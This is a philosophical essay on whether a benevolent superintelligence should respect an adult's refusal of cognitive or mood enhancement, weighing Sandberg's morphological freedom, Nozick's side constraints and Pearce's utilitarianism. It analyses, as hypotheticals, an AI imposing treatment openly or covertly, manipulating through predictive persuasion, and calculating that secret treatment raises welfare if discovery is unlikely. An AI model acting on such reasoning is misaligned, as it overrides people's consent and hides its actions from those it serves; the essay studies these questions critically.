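# Should a superintelligence respect the choice to stay unenhanced? Individual autonomy and total welfare in transhumanist ethics

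## What it means to refuse enhancement, and what a superintelligence could do about it

Transhumanism is an intellectual and political movement that aims to use technology to take humans past their present biological limits, such as ageing and the ordinary range of intelligence and mood. In *The Transhumanist FAQ*, Nick Bostrom (2003) presents it as an outgrowth of humanism that adds technology to the older methods of education and culture. Its central proposal is enhancement, which means changing the body or brain to raise a capacity or a person's wellbeing beyond what health alone requires. Much of the debate is about whether people should be free to have enhancement, but another question is whether they should be free to refuse it when it would be good for them. That question is hardest when a superintelligence, an AI that far outperforms humans in nearly every intellectual task, is able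 to override the refusal. It could foresee the results of enhancement better than the person refusing, and could carry it out without her help.

### Ruth's refusal

Ruth is an informed adult. A superintelligence offers her a treatment, free and without medical risk, that would greatly raise her intelligence and her happiness. She reads the description, asks questions, believes the answers and declines. She says she likes the life she has and does not want to become someone who would find it small. The superintelligence wants Ruth and everyone else to fare well, and it could treat her without her consent.

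The case deliberately excludes danger, price and unequal access, which are common grounds for objecting to enhancement, so that only the refusal remains. It also stipulates that the treatment would be good for Ruth, which is a large assumption. Porter (2017), in *Bioethics and Transhumanism*, argues that transhumanists treat values such as health and enhancement as fixed, when the standards behind them differ between communities and change over time, partly because of new technologies. Posthumans, beings whose capacities far exceed those of any present human, might well class a normal human mind of today as disabled. If Ruth's neighbours became posthuman, they could describe the treatment she turned down as ordinary medicine. We therefore need a standard for judging what is good for Ruth, which could be her own or that of the person she would become.

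Ruth is a refuser, meaning an informed adult who declines an available enhancement. The term does not cover children or people who have never heard of the enhancement.

### What the superintelligence could do

Its options form a rough scale, which starts where the decision lies wholly with Ruth and ends where none of it does.

1. It could leave her alone, accepting her answer and not raising the matter again.
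2. It could offer, keeping the treatment available and reminding her of it now and then with accurate information.
3. It could persuade, using what it knows of Ruth to pick the arguments and the moments most likely to move her.
4. It could make enhancement the default, so that Ruth receives the treatment on a set date unless she opts out.
5. It could attach a cost to refusal, such as a yearly tax or the loss of certain jobs.
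6. It could impose the treatment openly, against her stated refusal and with her knowledge.
7. It could impose the treatment covertly, through her drinking water, say, so that Ruth notices only that her days have become easier.

Steps 6 and 7 are both forced enhancement, but they differ in whether she knows afterwards what happened. She can protest, seek redress or ask for a reversal only if she knows.

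The order of the middle steps is open to dispute. A small tax might leave Ruth freer than an argument composed by a mind that can predict her reaction to each sentence. If the opt-out form for a default never reaches her, the default is hard to distinguish from covert treatment. Some writers say where they would stop on such a scale. Julian Savulescu, a bioethicist, holds that prospective parents should select, of the children they could have, the one likely to have the best life. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, Bostrom explains that this "should" justifies persuasion but not coercion, which puts Savulescu's principle at step 3. But the principle is about selecting embryos, so it doesn't settle how to treat an adult who has refused enhancement.

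Porter discusses a short story by Ted Chiang about a drug that imitates a small brain lesion and leaves people unable to see beauty in faces. One school in the story requires its pupils to take the drug, while a college elsewhere encourages it but leaves it optional. The drug's campaigners say they don't plan to enforce its use, though they acknowledge that software can guess from a person's eye movements whether she has taken it. Porter remarks that the drug only really works if everyone uses it. Each person who refuses therefore reduces the benefit to others, which gives the campaigners a continuing reason to move from encouraging the drug to requiring it. Ruth's treatment is different because it would work on her whatever her neighbours did.

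### Three reasons for overriding her

The superintelligence might think that making Ruth happier and more capable is reason enough to treat her. This would be paternalism, which means overriding or steering a person's choice for that person's own good.

The superintelligence might instead act to prevent harm to others. Suppose that anyone in Ruth's town can now make a deadly pathogen at home, and that her unenhanced judgement makes her careless. The reason for treating her would then be to protect her neighbours, whether or not she also benefited. But protecting them may not require changing her brain, since keeping the equipment away from her might work just as well.

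A superintelligence might also aim to increase total welfare. Suppose an enhanced Ruth would discover valuable medicines. Her refusal harms no one in the ordinary sense, because it leaves nobody worse off than they would have been without her. But aggregate welfare, the sum of everyone's wellbeing, is lower than it could have been. Unlike the other two reasons, this one can apply even when the treatment would be bad for Ruth and her refusal would wrong nobody. For example, if the treatment lowered Ruth's wellbeing by 10 units and raised that of each of twenty strangers by 1, the total would rise by 10.

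Advocates often conflate the user's own good with the protection of others. In Chiang's story, a campaigner appeals to the user's own good by calling the drug "assisted maturity". Parents of children with burns and bone cancer appeal to the protection of others, having moved to the school that requires the drug because it spares their children ostracism. Someone who rejects the claim that the drug is good for them must still answer the claim that it protects others.

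### The ethical terms

Autonomy is governing one's own life by one's own judgement and values. Bostrom defines it as "the ability and right of individuals to plan and choose their own lives". Treating Ruth by force would violate that right, but it might well increase the ability, because a more intelligent Ruth would plan better. Someone who thinks of autonomy as a good to promote could therefore favour forced enhancement in its name, while someone who thinks of it as a limit on how others may treat Ruth could not.

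A negative right obliges other people not to interfere, while a positive right obliges them to provide something. Ruth claims a negative right when she asks to stay as she is, whereas a poor man who asks for the treatment she refuses at public expense claims a positive one. Transhumanists call Ruth's right morphological freedom, which is the right to modify one's own body and mind or to keep them unmodified. The researcher Anders Sandberg has offered a derivation of this right.

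How well such a right protects Ruth depends on its foundation. The philosopher Patrick Hopkins (2008) compares several in *Is enhancement worthy of being a right?*. If the right rests on autonomy alone, the act of choosing matters more than what is chosen. Hopkins finds this empty, because it would protect a person's right to impair herself as firmly as her right to enhance herself. But it would help Ruth, since it would protect her refusal even if refusing were a poor choice. Hopkins thinks that interests, the things a person needs for a life worth having, give a stronger defence of a right to enhancement. Interests protect Ruth less securely, since the treatment could serve her interests in health and knowledge, but the usual lists of interests also include bodily integrity and autonomy. Hopkins adds that philosophers have no agreed test for which rights people have. Jeremy Bentham, the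 founder of utilitarianism, dismissed the natural rights of the American and French revolutionaries as "nonsense upon stilts".

The best-known limit on interference comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Under his harm principle, society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others. The principle rules out paternalism, so Ruth could not be forced to accept enhancement for her own good, but it may still allow force to protect her neighbours. It also rules out forcing her in order to raise total welfare, provided that failing to benefit people does not count as harming them. Mill blurred that distinction a little by allowing society to compel people to give evidence in court or to save a life.

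Mill also allowed a bystander to seize a man who is about to step onto an unsafe bridge, if there is no time to warn him, because the man does not want to fall into the river. This is soft paternalism, which interferes with a choice that is not fully the person's own because she is misinformed, confused or under pressure. Hard paternalism overrides an informed and voluntary choice. Overriding Ruth's choice for her own good is hard paternalism as the case stands, but a superintelligence could try to reclassify it as soft by arguing that no human understands enhanced life well enough to refuse it knowingly.

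Utilitarians hold that an act is right when it produces at least as much total wellbeing as any alternative. Everyone's wellbeing counts equally, and gains to some people can make up for losses to others. Utilitarians are one kind of consequentialist. All consequentialists judge acts by their outcomes, but some count things besides wellbeing as good, such as equality or autonomy itself. A side constraint, by contrast, is a limit on what may be done to a person that holds even when breaking it would produce more good.

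Consequentialists have nevertheless often defended individual liberty because, as Hopkins explains, authorities that decided for other people "almost always got it wrong", while a rational person was best placed to judge what would bring about good results. Mill's defence was partly of this kind, since he declined to rely on any abstract right apart from utility. This argument assumes that authorities are poor judges of other people's good. A human official who wants to enhance Ruth therefore has good reason to doubt his own judgement, but a benevolent superintelligence that really does know better has much less. A consequentialist who still wants the superintelligence to leave her alone will need another argument.

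### Where the debate came from

The modern debate grew out of small groups in the 1980s and 1990s. The philosopher Max More and Tom Morrow started *Extropy* magazine in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* credits More with the first definition of transhumanism in its modern sense. His 1990 wording, quoted by Porter, was "a class of philosophies that seek to guide us towards a posthuman condition". More's own version, extropianism, clearly leaned libertarian at first. In *The Extropian Principles*, More (1996) rejected coercion both for the "good of the whole" and to protect the individual, which ruled out two of the three reasons for overriding Ruth.

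More then spent two years looking for a name for the idea. In *Re: The Extropian Principles* (1996), a message to the extropians' mailing list, he planned to make self-ownership a core principle. By September 1998 he had doubts, because ownership is mainly a political concept, and in *Re: Extropian Principles 3.0* (1998) he considered "Personal Autonomy" instead. Version 3.0 of his *The Extropian Principles* (1998) uses the name "Self-Direction". It says that Extropians decide for themselves how to change "or to stay the same", and that those who want to improve other people use only voluntary means.

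His arguments for this were partly about the limits of planners. More wrote in version 3.0 that no group of experts can understand and control a society of "other individuals like themselves". A superintelligence is not an individual like Ruth, so this argument applies less well to it. His other argument, from the 1996 text, is that compulsion cuts the link between a person's choices and what happens to her, and so destroys her responsibility for her own life. That argument holds up better when the planner is a superintelligence.

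Bostrom and the British utilitarian David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in early 1998 for transhumanists of all political views. On 8 April that year, Bostrom (1998) announced a founding statement, *Transhumanist Declaration*, in a version that "will have to do for now", which the movement later revised. Clause 4 of a seven-clause text, which Bostrom dated to 2002 and reprinted in the journal edition of *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, asserts a "moral right for those who so wish" to extend their capacities by technology. The board of Humanity+, as the Association is now called, adopted the current eight-clause text in March 2009. In clause 8, *The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 2009) favours allowing individuals "wide personal choice" over how they enable their lives.

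The later wording is broader but weaker, because favouring a choice is less than asserting a right to it. Both clauses concern using technology, and neither mentions refusing it. A refuser would have to rely on clause 6 of the current text, which calls for respect for autonomy and individual rights. Clause 7, in both versions, advocates the wellbeing of all sentience. Neither text ranks wellbeing against choice, which fits Porter's complaint that transhumanists pursue values they cannot all maximise at once. The FAQ covers people like Ruth explicitly. In it, Bostrom wrote that transhumanists seek a world in which individuals "may choose to remain unenhanced or choose to be enhanced" and in which others respect either choice.

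### Five positions on Ruth's case

Defenders of rights over one's own body and mind hold that a superintelligence must respect Ruth's refusal as long as she endangers nobody, however much good the treatment would do. Those who argue from total welfare hold that it should do whatever produces the most wellbeing overall, and that her refusal matters only insofar as it affects that total. Advocates of compulsory enhancement hold that once one person can cause mass deaths, a society may require enhancements that some people would refuse, above all moral bioenhancement, which is biomedical change meant to make people behave more morally. Others would let a benevolent superintelligence decide, guided by Ruth's extrapolated volition, meaning what she would want if she knew more, thought faster and were more the person she wished to be. Advocates of coexistence want enhanced and unenhanced people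 to live side by side, under institutions that ensure each group has the means to keep living in its own way.

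## The case from rights over one's own body and mind

Defenders of this position think Ruth's refusal should settle the matter, even if the superintelligence correctly predicts how well the treatment would turn out. They therefore have to show where the right to refuse comes from and why a large benefit doesn't override it. Anders Sandberg's derivation of morphological freedom addresses the first question, and the American philosopher Robert Nozick's account of side constraints addresses the second.

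### Sandberg's derivation

Sandberg (2013) derives the right from more familiar ones in *Morphological Freedom*, the published version of a talk he gave in Berlin in 2001. He credits many of the arguments to the earlier writers Ingemar Nordin and Tibor Machan.

1. People have a right to life, meaning that others may not prevent them from surviving. They also have a right to seek happiness, without which there would be little point in being free to live.
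2. These rights require freedom. People have to act in their own interest to survive, and they differ over what happiness is. Even people with the same goal disagree about how to reach it, so they need room to try different approaches and compare them.
3. Freedom requires a right to one's own body. Anyone who can threaten a person's body can make her obey, and changes to her body can affect her pursuit of happiness.
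4. Freedom and the right to one's body together give a right to modify the body, because one person's happiness may depend on dyeing her hair and another's on changing sex. Sandberg includes the brain. Freedom of thought implies freedom of brain activity, and preventing changes to the brain would close off mental states that people could otherwise reach.

Sandberg calls morphological freedom a negative right. If he wants green skin, nobody may stop him, but nobody has to help him either. For the same reason, nobody may force him to change. His later chapter, *Morphological freedom and the limits to transforming the body*, divides the right into a liberty to act on one's own body and a claim that others not interfere, which is the part Ruth relies on.

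She also needs less of the derivation than someone who wants enhancement. The third step, the right to her own body, is enough to bar the superintelligence from interfering with it, so her case holds even if the fourth step fails.

Sandberg nevertheless treats the freedom to change and the freedom not to change as "two sides of the same coin", partly for political reasons. People support a rule that only protects them from coercion to the extent that they feel threatened, and he expects that fear to fade as new treatments become familiar. If the same right also lets people use the treatments they want, enthusiasts have a reason to defend it, and refusers benefit from their support. This political prediction looks weakest where enthusiasts gain from everyone taking the treatment, as with the drug in Chiang's story.

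A theory can also support one of the two freedoms without the other. In a later chapter, Sandberg discusses thinkers, including Nikolai Fyodorov and Ray Kurzweil, whose work contains something like a duty to approach posthumanity. Under such a duty, a person who doesn't want to change fails to contribute to the future of the species. Sandberg concludes that this view can't support an open-ended negative right.

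Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) gives a milder version of the general transhumanist position, in which individuals should have "broad discretion" over which enhancement technologies they apply to themselves. Bostrom was answering bioconservatives, who would ban many enhancements, so he was concerned with prohibition rather than compulsion. He also argued that posthumans could have dignity without humans losing theirs, which would leave Ruth's moral standing intact in a town of posthumans. But broad discretion can have exceptions, whereas Sandberg holds that no social circumstances make it acceptable to overrule someone's morphological freedom.

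### The argument from error

Sandberg thinks that protection from coercive biomedicine may be the strongest reason to treat the right as basic. He argues that governments and large organisations have always committed the worst misuses of biomedicine, because one bad decision by a central authority affects many people who have little recourse. Individuals may make mistakes just as often, but the consequences fall on them alone.

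If individuals and officials are equally likely to choose badly, leaving the decision to individuals doesn't reduce the expected number of mistakes, but it does prevent everyone from going wrong at once. Suppose that a million people each decide whether to accept a treatment, and that each has a 5 per cent chance of choosing badly. About 50,000 will. If an official with the same error rate makes one decision that is right or wrong for all of them, there is a 95 per cent chance that nobody suffers from a mistake and a 5 per cent chance that a million people do. The average is 50,000 in both cases. Avoiding a universal mistake matters if it would be hard to reverse, or if nobody would remain unchanged for comparison.

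If a superintelligence is wrong only once in a thousand such decisions, the expected number of victims falls to 1,000, and a defender of individual choice has to rely on the 0.1 per cent chance of a mistake that affects everyone. Deciding person by person, instead of setting one policy, would keep the superintelligence's errors about particular people separate, although a flaw in its general theory of wellbeing would still affect every decision. The argument from error therefore has some force against enhancing everybody, but almost none against treating Ruth alone, because a mistake about her would not be repeated across the population.

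Sandberg also objects that policymakers are tempted to adjust society-wide policies for their own benefit, and that these policies coerce people into acting against their beliefs. A benevolent superintelligence would not be tempted in this way. Its policies would still coerce people, however rarely it made mistakes, but this is an objection only if people already have a right against such coercion.

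In Sandberg's main example, treatments can restore function to many disabled people, and an official in a national health service wants to save money by curing them. Many would welcome the cure. Others have built their disability into their self-image, often with enormous effort, and see the suggestion of a cure as an attack on their dignity. Sandberg objects that forcing the cure on them would violate their autonomy, even if the official is right that the treatments work and that the savings would benefit society.

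The example is a good parallel to Ruth's case, but it also raises the problem of how much refusal may burden other people. In a blog post, *Review of the cyborg bill of rights 1.0*, Sandberg writes that morphological freedom "should not unduly externalize its costs on the rest of society". The official could object that people who decline the cure do exactly this. Whether the right protects them then depends on what counts as undue, and a right that no longer holds once refusal burdens society enough is weaker than the one in the 2001 talk.

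### Whether the steps follow

Having a right does not automatically give a person a right to whatever would help her exercise it. Ruth's right to life, for example, gives her no right to her neighbour's food. Each step in the derivation therefore needs a close connection between one right and the next, and a superintelligence weakens some of these connections.

People normally have to act freely to survive, but a superintelligence could keep Ruth alive whatever she did. There is also less need to try different approaches if the superintelligence already knows how they would turn out. Nozick considers a similar argument, that we should let others live in their own way because we may learn from their example, and finds it insufficient.

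Sandberg's point about differing conceptions of happiness holds up better. He starts from a right to seek happiness, and making Ruth happy in a way she rejects doesn't satisfy that right. His remark that changes to a person's body can affect her pursuit of happiness fits Ruth's situation exactly. But the argument works only if the right to seek happiness already means a right to seek it according to one's own conception, which is most of what the derivation was meant to prove. Someone who thinks being happy is what matters will reject that premise.

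In his blog post, Sandberg leaves the justification of the starting rights to the reader and describes his framework as largely based on interests. Interests are a less secure foundation for Ruth's refusal than autonomy, because she needs a reason why serving her interests isn't enough to override it.

### Nozick's side constraints

Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, distinguishes between minimising violations of rights and treating rights as side constraints, which limit one's own actions. Suppose that a mob will kill several people unless an official punishes an innocent man. The official should punish him if the goal is to minimise violations, but must not if rights are side constraints, even though more violations will follow. A superintelligence that aimed only to minimise violations could still forcibly treat Ruth whenever doing so prevented two other people from being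 forcibly treated.

Nozick bases side constraints on the separateness of persons. Someone who goes to the dentist accepts pain now and receives the benefit later. Nozick argues that a larger gain to others cannot justify a loss to one person in the same way, because society is a group of separate people, not a single being that feels both the loss and the gain. The person who bears the loss gets nothing that makes up for it. If the superintelligence enhanced Ruth at a cost to her so that others could have new medicines, it would be using her for their benefit.

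If this succeeds, it answers the argument from total welfare, but it does not by itself answer paternalism. When the treatment is good for Ruth, she bears the burden and also gets the benefit, as a patient does at the dentist's. Nozick wrote that "further steps would be needed" to rule out force used for a person's own good, and that these would have to focus on the fact that each individual has his own life to lead.

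Nozick only sketches those steps. He suggests that people are distinguished by their ability to guide their lives by an overall conception they have chosen, and he conjectures that a person gives life meaning by shaping it in this way. A sympathetic restatement (Essential Scholars, 2022) presents this capacity as what side constraints protect. The idea fits Ruth, who declined because she likes the life she has. Nozick also imagines a transformation machine that turns people into whatever sort of person they want to be, and he notes that some would not use it because it seems like cheating. He is most disturbed that such machines would live our lives for us.

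But Nozick doesn't answer his own objection: if meaningful lives matter so much, why not maximise the total amount of meaning, as utilitarians maximise happiness? A superintelligence might expect Ruth to lead a more meaningful life if she were enhanced. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* concludes that he offers suggestive material but no compelling argument that, because each person has ends of her own, she has a right against interference that would benefit her.

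### Self-ownership

Self-ownership would close the gap more directly. It means a person has the same kind of authority over herself that an owner has over a thing. Sandberg links morphological freedom to self-ownership and self-direction, citing More, who set out the idea of self-ownership in *Self-Ownership: A Core Extropian Virtue* (January 1998).

An owner's authority doesn't depend on making good decisions. If a builder offers to renovate Ruth's house for free, she can refuse even if the work would double its value. Legal theorists say that a property rule protects her house when nobody may alter it without her consent. A liability rule would let the builder go ahead without asking if he compensated her for any loss.

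The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds both kinds of rule in Nozick. In his chapter on risk, he allows some violations of a person's boundaries if compensation follows. This rule would not protect Ruth from a treatment that leaves her better off, because there would be no loss to compensate. In his chapter on distributive justice, he returns to the stronger rule and describes earlier theorists who thought each person had a right to decide what would become of himself. That passage is the closest he comes to stating a doctrine of self-ownership.

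Ruth needs the property rule, which existing law sometimes applies to the body. According to Sandberg's blog post, American courts have generally refused to let police remove bullets from people's bodies as evidence, although doing so would have served the public.

Self-ownership lacks an independent argument. Econlib's *Rights, Restrictions, and Reality*, an essay on fifty years of Nozick's book, finds in the book the idea that nobody could by nature have a claim to own another person. If so, the superintelligence doesn't own Ruth. But it doesn't follow that she owns herself, because people may not be the sort of thing that anyone owns. A paternalist can also agree that he doesn't own Ruth and still believe he ought to help her. Self-ownership precisely states the conviction that Ruth should have the final say, but it gives people who doubt that conviction little reason to accept it.

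### Exceptions and superior beings

Nozick leaves open two possible grounds for overriding Ruth's choice. He permits force in self-defence against a person who is a threat through no fault of her own, so Ruth's right might not protect her if her unenhanced judgement endangered her neighbours. He also declines to say whether side constraints hold when breaking them would avert what he calls "catastrophic moral horror".

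A third difficulty is that the constraint may depend on who is deciding. Nozick imagines beings from another planet who pass through every stage of human moral development and then through fourteen more, which they can't explain to us. They claim that they may sacrifice us for their own wellbeing. Nozick suggests that morality may forbid using people for the benefit of other people but permit it for the benefit of higher beings. Nobody has met such beings, so this theory and an absolute side constraint have the same implications in every case that humans have faced. We therefore can't use our conviction that an official may not enhance Ruth by force to decide which theory is correct.

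The hierarchical theory would still forbid a benevolent superintelligence from sacrificing Ruth for other humans, because they have the same moral status as she does. It might permit sacrificing her for posthumans, if their greater capacities gave them a higher status. Ruth could also object that greater intelligence does not by itself confer higher moral status. Nozick likewise doubts that being very clever explains why anyone has special protection.

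### What others owe a refuser

If morphological freedom is purely negative, other people owe Ruth only non-interference. The superintelligence may not enhance her, openly or covertly. On Nozick's view, a tax on refusal would also violate her rights, because it would take the fruits of her labour without her consent. But an employer who hires only enhanced people doesn't touch her body or take her property, and doctors who stop learning to treat unmodified bodies don't interfere with her either. Nozick describes a conception of rights on which failing to give someone things she badly needs does not violate her rights. So Ruth could keep her right in full while competitive pressure made it very hard to exercise.

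Sandberg partly recognises this in his example of the health official. He argues that banning coercive treatment would not be enough, because the official could still denounce disabled people as irresponsible for declining the cure. He therefore wants laws against discrimination and a public ethic of tolerance. These are sensible safeguards, but a law that makes an employer consider Ruth for a job requires more than leaving her alone. Either the right is not purely negative or the safeguards need another basis. Sandberg mentions compassion as one source of duties to help, but he doesn't develop the idea.

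Sandberg's critics want a stronger right. In his later chapter, Sandberg reports the disability scholar Gregor Wolbring's objection that a negative right favours the most able, who tend to set the standard of ability and can leave others behind. Dale Carrico argues that real consent needs positive conditions, such as trustworthy information, a guaranteed income and universal healthcare. Sandberg replies that this is largely the familiar dispute between liberals and social democrats over resources, rather than about what morphological freedom is. In the blog post, he admits to libertarian leanings and worries about who would pay and who would set the priorities.

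He may be right about the definition, but if Ruth can't earn a living or find a doctor without enhancement, there is little difference between forcing her and waiting for her to give in. Nozick's framework for utopia, in which people form their own communities, might help refusers support one another if they have the means.

### The cases Sandberg sets aside

Sandberg limits his argument to informed, consenting adults. He leaves out mentally ill people, "pre-persons" and deliberate changes to the brain's motivational systems, arguing that every ethical system has hard cases at its edges. This is a fair reply to anyone who uses hard cases to reject the whole right, but a superintelligence could create many more such cases.

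It might argue, for instance, that Ruth is to an enhanced person as a confused patient is to a healthy one, and so lacks the capacity to refuse. According to Sandberg's blog post, however, anyone who can understand and use a right deserves to have it. Ruth meets this threshold however far others surpass her, but children may not. The post gives them protection against what others do to them but not the full power to decide for themselves, so someone else has to decide whether a refuser's child receives the treatment.

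Changes to motivation are the most serious omission, because people seem especially inclined to refuse them. In a survey of students by Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008), cited in Sandberg's later chapter, between 35 and 54 per cent were willing to enhance traits such as reflexes, rote memory and mathematical ability, but only 13 per cent would enhance their empathy and 9 per cent their kindness. The drugs were hypothetical, so the figures are weak evidence of what the students would do if offered one, but they suggest that people are reluctant to change traits they identify with.

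The right is fairly easy to apply to such changes before the treatment, because Ruth refuses with the motives she already has. It is harder to apply afterwards. Suppose the superintelligence treats her covertly, then tells her what it did and offers to reverse it. Her new motives make her glad of the change, and she declines. She is now an informed adult refusing a modification to her brain, so morphological freedom forbids the superintelligence to reverse the change by force, even though the original treatment violated the same right.

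## The case from total welfare

If Ruth is treated covertly, is glad of the change and declines to go back, a utilitarian would not object to the outcome. She is happier than before, and if nobody else is worse off, the treatment did good and reversing it would do harm. But a utilitarian has to explain why the superintelligence should ever have waited for her consent.

The argument for not waiting starts from the claim that only wellbeing is good in itself, and that a gain counts the same however it comes about. The treatment would raise Ruth's wellbeing, so if she refuses it, she ends up with less than she could have had. A utilitarian counts that shortfall the same as an injury of equal size. Respecting her refusal therefore needs a justification in terms of wellbeing.

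Autonomy matters to total welfare because people enjoy running their own lives and resent interference. A superintelligence can weigh these effects against any others. Suppose the treatment would give Ruth 20 units of wellbeing over the rest of her life, but forcing it on her would take away 3 through anger and humiliation. Force would then produce a net gain of 17 units. If an hour of persuasion would get her to agree with a loss of only 1 unit, the net gain would be 19, so the superintelligence should try persuasion first. It would try milder options before harsher ones, but only because they reduce welfare less. If persuasion failed, it would have no reason under this theory to stop there.

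### Pearce's project

David Pearce, who founded the World Transhumanist Association with Bostrom, has developed the practical side of this view further than most. In 1995 he published a manifesto, *The Hedonistic Imperative*, on his website HedWeb. It proposes to abolish suffering in all sentient life through genetic engineering and nanotechnology, and it treats value as a kind of experience that biology can maximise. The journalist Katherine Power reports in *The End of Suffering* (2006) that Pearce considers the project "ethically mandatory" on utilitarian grounds.

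Pearce thinks social reform can't abolish suffering. In *Can Biotechnology Abolish Suffering?* (2017), a collection of his essays, he cites twin studies showing that each person's mood varies around a partly heritable level, the hedonic set-point. Feedback in the brain pulls people back towards this level after good or bad fortune, so a richer or fairer society wouldn't make them much happier for long. He considers several ways of changing the brain instead. Electrodes in its reward centres would give constant bliss, but people who had them would stop responding to their surroundings and lose interest in raising children. Ideal mood drugs would avoid these problems, but people would have to take them from birth. He prefers editing genes so that people are born with a much higher set-point.

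Such people would still have better and worse moods that guided their behaviour, but even the worst moods would be pleasant. Talking to Ludwig Raal in *Happiness, Ethics, & Consciousness* (2025), Pearce put the present human range at −10 to +10 and imagined a future range of +70 to +100.

This sounds less threatening to Ruth than a treatment that also raises her intelligence, since she could keep her friends and values and simply enjoy them more. Pearce makes the same point to William Joy in *The Hedonistic Imperative: 30 Years On* (2025), but then calls it the "homely story" he tells conservative audiences. In practice, he expects the change to transform life in ways we can't imagine. Ruth feared becoming someone who would find her present life small, and Pearce gives her little reason to think she was wrong.

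Pearce also uses a thought experiment against people who want to stay as they are. Suppose we met an alien civilisation whose members had lived in lifelong bliss for ages. He doubts that more than a tiny fraction of us would urge them to bring suffering back. He infers that our attachment to our own condition is largely status quo bias, a preference for things just because they are already that way. The thought experiment suggests that few people value suffering for its own sake. It is less effective against Ruth, because the aliens want to stay as they are too. Someone who would leave both the aliens and Ruth alone may just think they should decide for themselves, and may have no bias towards the present state of either.

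Pearce is a negative utilitarian who accepts the label "lexical", which means that preventing suffering always comes first and happiness matters only as a tiebreaker between outcomes with equal suffering. A classical utilitarian, who weighs happiness and suffering on one scale, would object that Ruth gives up an enormous amount of happiness by staying at +5 when she could be at +80. Pearce's first concern is whether she ever falls below zero. If she does, as nearly everyone does in grief or illness, her refusal preserves suffering that the treatment would have ended.

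### What Pearce says about people who decline

His remarks leave unclear whether people could refuse enhancement. When Joy asks whether human-like minds have any place in the future, he says no, and that "archaic humans should be reprogrammed or retired", with no exception for people who object. But he usually describes his target as involuntary suffering, and in the introduction to his 2017 collection he looks forward to a time when experience below zero is optional. Under that wording, the project would not cover a person who chose to keep her capacity to suffer.

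In the same interview with Joy, he imagines that the world's last unpleasant experience might occur among "ideological holdouts on a Reservation", like the one in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. He calls the scenario fanciful. It is disrespectful to the holdouts, whose refusal he attributes to ideology or a personality disorder, but in it they remain unenhanced.

Mostly he expects opposition to fade. He compares his project with surgical anaesthesia, which met scattered religious objections for little more than fifteen years before everyone took it for granted. Opposition may be harder to overcome this time. Power cites a poll for a BBC series in which 72 per cent of people said they would not take a legal drug that made them happy, even with no side effects. In the same poll, 81 per cent wanted the government to aim for the greatest happiness rather than the greatest wealth. The drug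 was hypothetical, so the answers may not predict behaviour, but they suggest that many people want a happier society and would still refuse to take a drug to achieve it.

Refusers who have children are a greater difficulty for Pearce, because they would pass on genes that allow suffering. In HedWeb's *Objections*, he responds to a critic who argues that the project can succeed only if everyone adopts its values or a coercive state imposes them. Pearce concedes that suffering will persist as long as some people reproduce naturally and reject the other mood treatments. But he predicts that humans will also conquer ageing and will then have to control reproduction, whatever they think about happiness, because they would otherwise run out of room.

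This moves the coercion elsewhere without removing it. Pearce admits that libertarians will find his words as uncomfortable to read as he found them to write. He suggests that biotechnology could reduce the craving for children when people can't have them. He asks who would control switching such desires on and off, but doesn't answer. By 2025 he was telling Joy that the old genes would persist indefinitely unless all prospective parents worldwide accepted editing. He gave this as a reason to expect several more centuries of suffering, and didn't propose using force to shorten that time.

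The political theorist Charles Rubin thinks Pearce's principles nevertheless lead to intervention. In *What is the Good of Transhumanism?* (2008), he quotes Pearce's claim that we should seek out and end suffering on Earth and elsewhere in the cosmos. Rubin then asks us to imagine a rescue fleet arriving here to rebuild human psychology and the natural world. Most people would be alarmed, and on Rubin's reading Pearce could treat their alarm only as a symptom of their evolved brains.

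A superintelligence would be in much the same position as the fleet. The passage Rubin quotes is about places where no one is intelligent enough to end the suffering, so it doesn't clearly cover Ruth, who understands the cure and has declined it. But Pearce justifies the rescue by how bad suffering is, and Ruth's suffering is no less bad because she understands the cure.

### Fear of being overridden

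Pearce does give one good reason for leaving people alone, though he was answering an objection on another subject. Negative utilitarianism seems to imply that we should painlessly destroy a blissful civilisation to spare it a single pinprick. In his conversation with Raal, Pearce replies that people's distress at the prospect of destruction would be far worse than the pinprick, and adds, "Everyone should feel safe." He also says there that he would press a hypothetical switch that ended all suffering, but that he wants the law to enshrine the sanctity of life.

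Those two views are compatible if Pearce is an indirect utilitarian. Indirect utilitarians ultimately judge everything by wellbeing, but think people should follow rules and respect rights because this produces more wellbeing than calculating case by case. A right to refuse enhancement could be one of those rights. Pearce doesn't apply his remark about safety to people who refuse enhancement, but it could easily be extended to them.

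Suppose that 1,000 people in a population of a million refuse the treatment, and that overriding each refusal would add 20 units of welfare, for a total gain of 20,000. If the superintelligence does this openly, everyone learns that it will override refusals, and even people who wanted the treatment may wonder what it will impose on them next. If each of the million loses just 0.05 units from feeling less safe, the total loss is 50,000, and the policy leaves the population 30,000 units worse off. The policy reduces total welfare whenever the average loss is more than 0.02 units per person.

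This defence of Ruth depends on people knowing about the treatment. If the superintelligence treats the 1,000 covertly and nobody finds out, nobody feels less safe and total welfare rises by 20,000 units. The loss from fear must then be weighted by the chance of discovery. If discovery would cause a loss of 50,000, covert treatment raises expected welfare as long as the chance of discovery is below 40 per cent. Discovery might well frighten people more than an open policy would, because anyone's contentment could then be the result of tampering. If it reduced each person's welfare by 0.2 units, the loss would be 200,000 and the threshold would fall to 10 per cent. A human government could rarely be so confident of keeping such a secret, but a superintelligence might be.

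The defence is also strongest when refusers are a small minority. If they made up 72 per cent of the million, as in the poll Power cites, overriding them would gain 14.4 million units, and fear would have to lower welfare by an average of 14.4 units per person to cancel the gain. A majority facing forced treatment would probably be more frightened than bystanders, but it is odd for a right to refuse to get weaker as more people want to use it.

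The calculation changes under Pearce's own theory, lexical negative utilitarianism. Suppose the refusers are not suffering, so the 20 units are purely extra happiness. The theory then rules out the open policy, however large the gain, because the policy makes the population anxious and anxiety is a form of suffering. If the superintelligence acts in secret and causes no anxiety, suffering is equal either way, and the theory favours treating all 1,000 because that produces more happiness.

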